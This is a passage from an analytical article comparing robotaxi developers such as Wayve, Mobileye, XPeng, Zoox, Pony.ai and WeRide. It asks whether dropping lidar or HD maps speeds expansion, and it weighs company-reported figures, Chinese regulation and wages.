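The tour is much weaker evidence about driverless operation, because the distances were short. If the cars covered 100 miles in each city, or 9,000 miles in all, software that made a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles would have had a 41 per cent chance of finishing without one. Showing a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers takes at least 800,000 miles without an injury, about 90 times as far. The number of cities also doesn't show how often the person at the wheel had to step in, which would matter most.

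To run such a system without a person in the car, Wayve needs the same backup hardware, remote staff, depots and permits as a company that uses maps. Above all, it needs enough local miles to show that errors are rare. In the September post, Paxton still treated Wayve as a company without a driverless taxi service, nine years after its founders set out to drive without HD maps.

Wayve's slow progress is fair but inconclusive evidence against the claim that maps slow expansion. Wayve had no maps to wait for, yet it still hadn't reached driverless service while Waymo, which uses maps, was opening in city after city. But Wayve has had a small fraction of Waymo's money, and its main business is licensing software to carmakers. Wayve does without maps but hasn't given up lidar. Nissan plans to sell cars with Wayve's software from its 2027 financial year, and the prototype Nissan showed had eleven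 cameras, five radars and a lidar.

### Can a company drop one and keep the other?

Musk rejected both lidar and HD maps, and most discussion treats the two as a single choice. Companies have built products with both, with only lidar, with only HD maps, and with neither.

| | Stored lane-level map | No such map |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Waymo, Apollo Go, Pony.ai, WeRide, Zoox, Mobileye's driverless system | Wayve's software in the Nissan prototype |
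| No lidar | Mobileye's camera-based driver assistance | Tesla, XPeng |

Tesla belongs in the right-hand column only with some allowance for its "light-map" method.

Mobileye builds its maps without sending out mapping cars. Cameras in customers' cars detect lane markings, road edges and signs as people drive, and each car uploads a compact description of about 10 kilobytes per kilometre. Mobileye's servers combine these descriptions into one map, which later cars use for localisation. This method removes most of the surveying cost and keeps maps of busy roads up to date. It covers quiet roads badly because few cars drive on them, as is also the case with Waymo's fleet.

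Mobileye sells driver assistance that uses these maps with cameras alone, but it adds lidar and radar for driverless cars. The Volkswagen vans it is equipping carry 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars. Mobileye designed the lidar and radar to work as a separate system that can check the cameras. Although the company has a strong commercial interest in cameras, it considers them sufficient only when the car has an attentive driver.

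XPeng stopped relying on HD maps first and dropped lidar later. In 2022, its city driver assistance worked only in the handful of cities where it had HD maps. The company then rebuilt the software to map the road as the car drove, and by January 2024 it reported coverage of 243 Chinese cities, with lidar still on its cars. According to Kothari (2025), in *Why Xpeng Is Taking Tesla's Controversial Approach To Autonomy*, XPeng had pioneered lidar in electric cars but later abandoned it, arguing that lidar data didn't help its AI system.

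XPeng's jump from a handful of cities to 243 is the strongest evidence from any of these companies that maps slow expansion. Maps did delay its driver assistance, which has to cover whole countries and relies on a human to catch mistakes. A taxi service that spends months testing in each city anyway would not see the same gain.

XPeng now has to find out whether the combination works with nobody at the wheel. Its robotaxi "operates without LiDAR or high-definition maps", XPeng (2026) announced in May when the first one came off the production line. XPeng calls this "pure vision" in the announcement and doesn't mention radar, which it kept on its first consumer saloon without lidar. The robotaxi shares its main hardware, including four of XPeng's own chips, with the company's flagship SUV, as newmobility.news reported in *Xpeng rolls first series-produced robotaxi off the line* (2026). The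 SUV sells for about $58,000, according to Electrek, which is about twice what Baidu said its lidar van cost. Much of the difference is comfort, and the SUV's figure is a retail price while the van's is the maker's own. But the four chips perform 3,000 trillion operations a second. Leaving out the sensors doesn't make the computer cheaper, and XPeng seems to have spent heavily on it.

XPeng also mass-produces cars, as the software premise requires. It delivered 118,390 in the third quarter of 2026, including more than 20,000 of the SUV, according to 黄's *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布* (2026). Its robotaxi programme is much smaller. Test rides with employees as passengers began in June and passed 2,000 within two months, according to 北京商报's *小鹏营收交付双增 盈利仍待规模兑现* (2026). That is about 33 rides a day across the whole programme, as many as WeRide's busiest car completed on its best day.

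In October Guangzhou allowed XPeng to offer demonstration rides throughout the city. Passengers would need an invitation code, and the service area would grow gradually (Monika, 2026, *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*). XPeng, which did not have to make a map, had received its road-test permit about nine months earlier, in January. In May it aimed to remove its safety officers by early 2027, but by August the target was sometime in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robotaxi completes over 2,000 internal tests in Guangzhou* (2026). XPeng plans to begin large-scale expansion in 2028, starting abroad.

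XPeng is at roughly the stage Tesla had reached in the summer of 2025, with cheap production, no need to make maps, and software that isn't yet ready to drive unsupervised. XPeng says in its announcement that the model can move between cities and even countries, but it plans to perfect the service in Guangzhou before offering it to partners elsewhere, which is how the companies that use maps began.

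Zoox is a useful comparison because it uses lidar and maps but also has a purpose-built car and its own factory in California. It opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. Its first rides were free because its federal exemption for a car without a steering wheel covered only demonstrations. Tesla's camera-only Cybercab later faced questions under the same rules.

### Laws, wages and company figures

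Every large driverless fleet except Tesla's uses both lidar and detailed maps. The combination may work better, or the companies that chose it may have started earlier, since lidar and maps were the obvious way to build a self-driving car ten years ago, when neural networks were much weaker. Pony.ai and WeRide date from 2016 and 2017, while XPeng set up its robotaxi unit in March 2026. About nine companies are too few to separate the effect of sensors from the effect of a ten-year head start.

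Chinese law also differs, in ways that can both slow and speed up the growth of robotaxi fleets. Cities license driverless cars area by area. Pony.ai ran two disconnected zones in Guangzhou until it obtained a further licence in April 2026, and now covers a single area of more than 1,000 square kilometres there. But city governments that want the industry can approve large fleets quickly. China also restricts surveying to licensed companies, which raises the cost of HD maps and gives carmakers such as XPeng a reason to avoid them that is unrelated to driving performance.

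Low wages in China make it harder for robotaxis to compete with human drivers, but they also make it cheaper to build the cars and annotate the maps. Labeling a map might cost more in Munich than in Guangzhou.

The biggest weakness of these figures is that nearly all of them come from the companies, which choose what to count. WeRide's can be checked against one another. Its robotaxi revenue was a little over 100 million yuan in the third quarter, and more than 90 per cent of that came from abroad, which leaves about 10 million for China. At the end of July it had about 1,400 robotaxis outside the Middle East, most of them in China. If each had given 21 rides a day, the total for the quarter would have been about 2.7 million rides, and WeRide would have earned less than 4 yuan (about 55 US cents) per ride. That is far too little to cover a car's costs. Either many of the cars weren't carrying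 paying passengers, or partners kept much of the fare. The claim that the Guangzhou cars cover their costs probably applies only to the busiest part of the fleet. 凤凰网 noted that WeRide disclosed no profit or loss per car.

Pony.ai says that its insurers cut the premium on its newest cars by 19 per cent at renewal, to about 40 per cent of the premium for a taxi with a human driver, down from about half in 2025. An insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk, so a lower premium is better evidence of safety than a company's own statement, though the figure comes from Pony.ai, which didn't name the insurers.

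London may soon provide a fairer comparison than any of these. Apollo Go is testing there with Uber and Lyft, Pony.ai is preparing to enter, Waymo has announced a service, and Wayve is based there. All four will face the same laws, wages and streets, but only Wayve will operate without an HD map.
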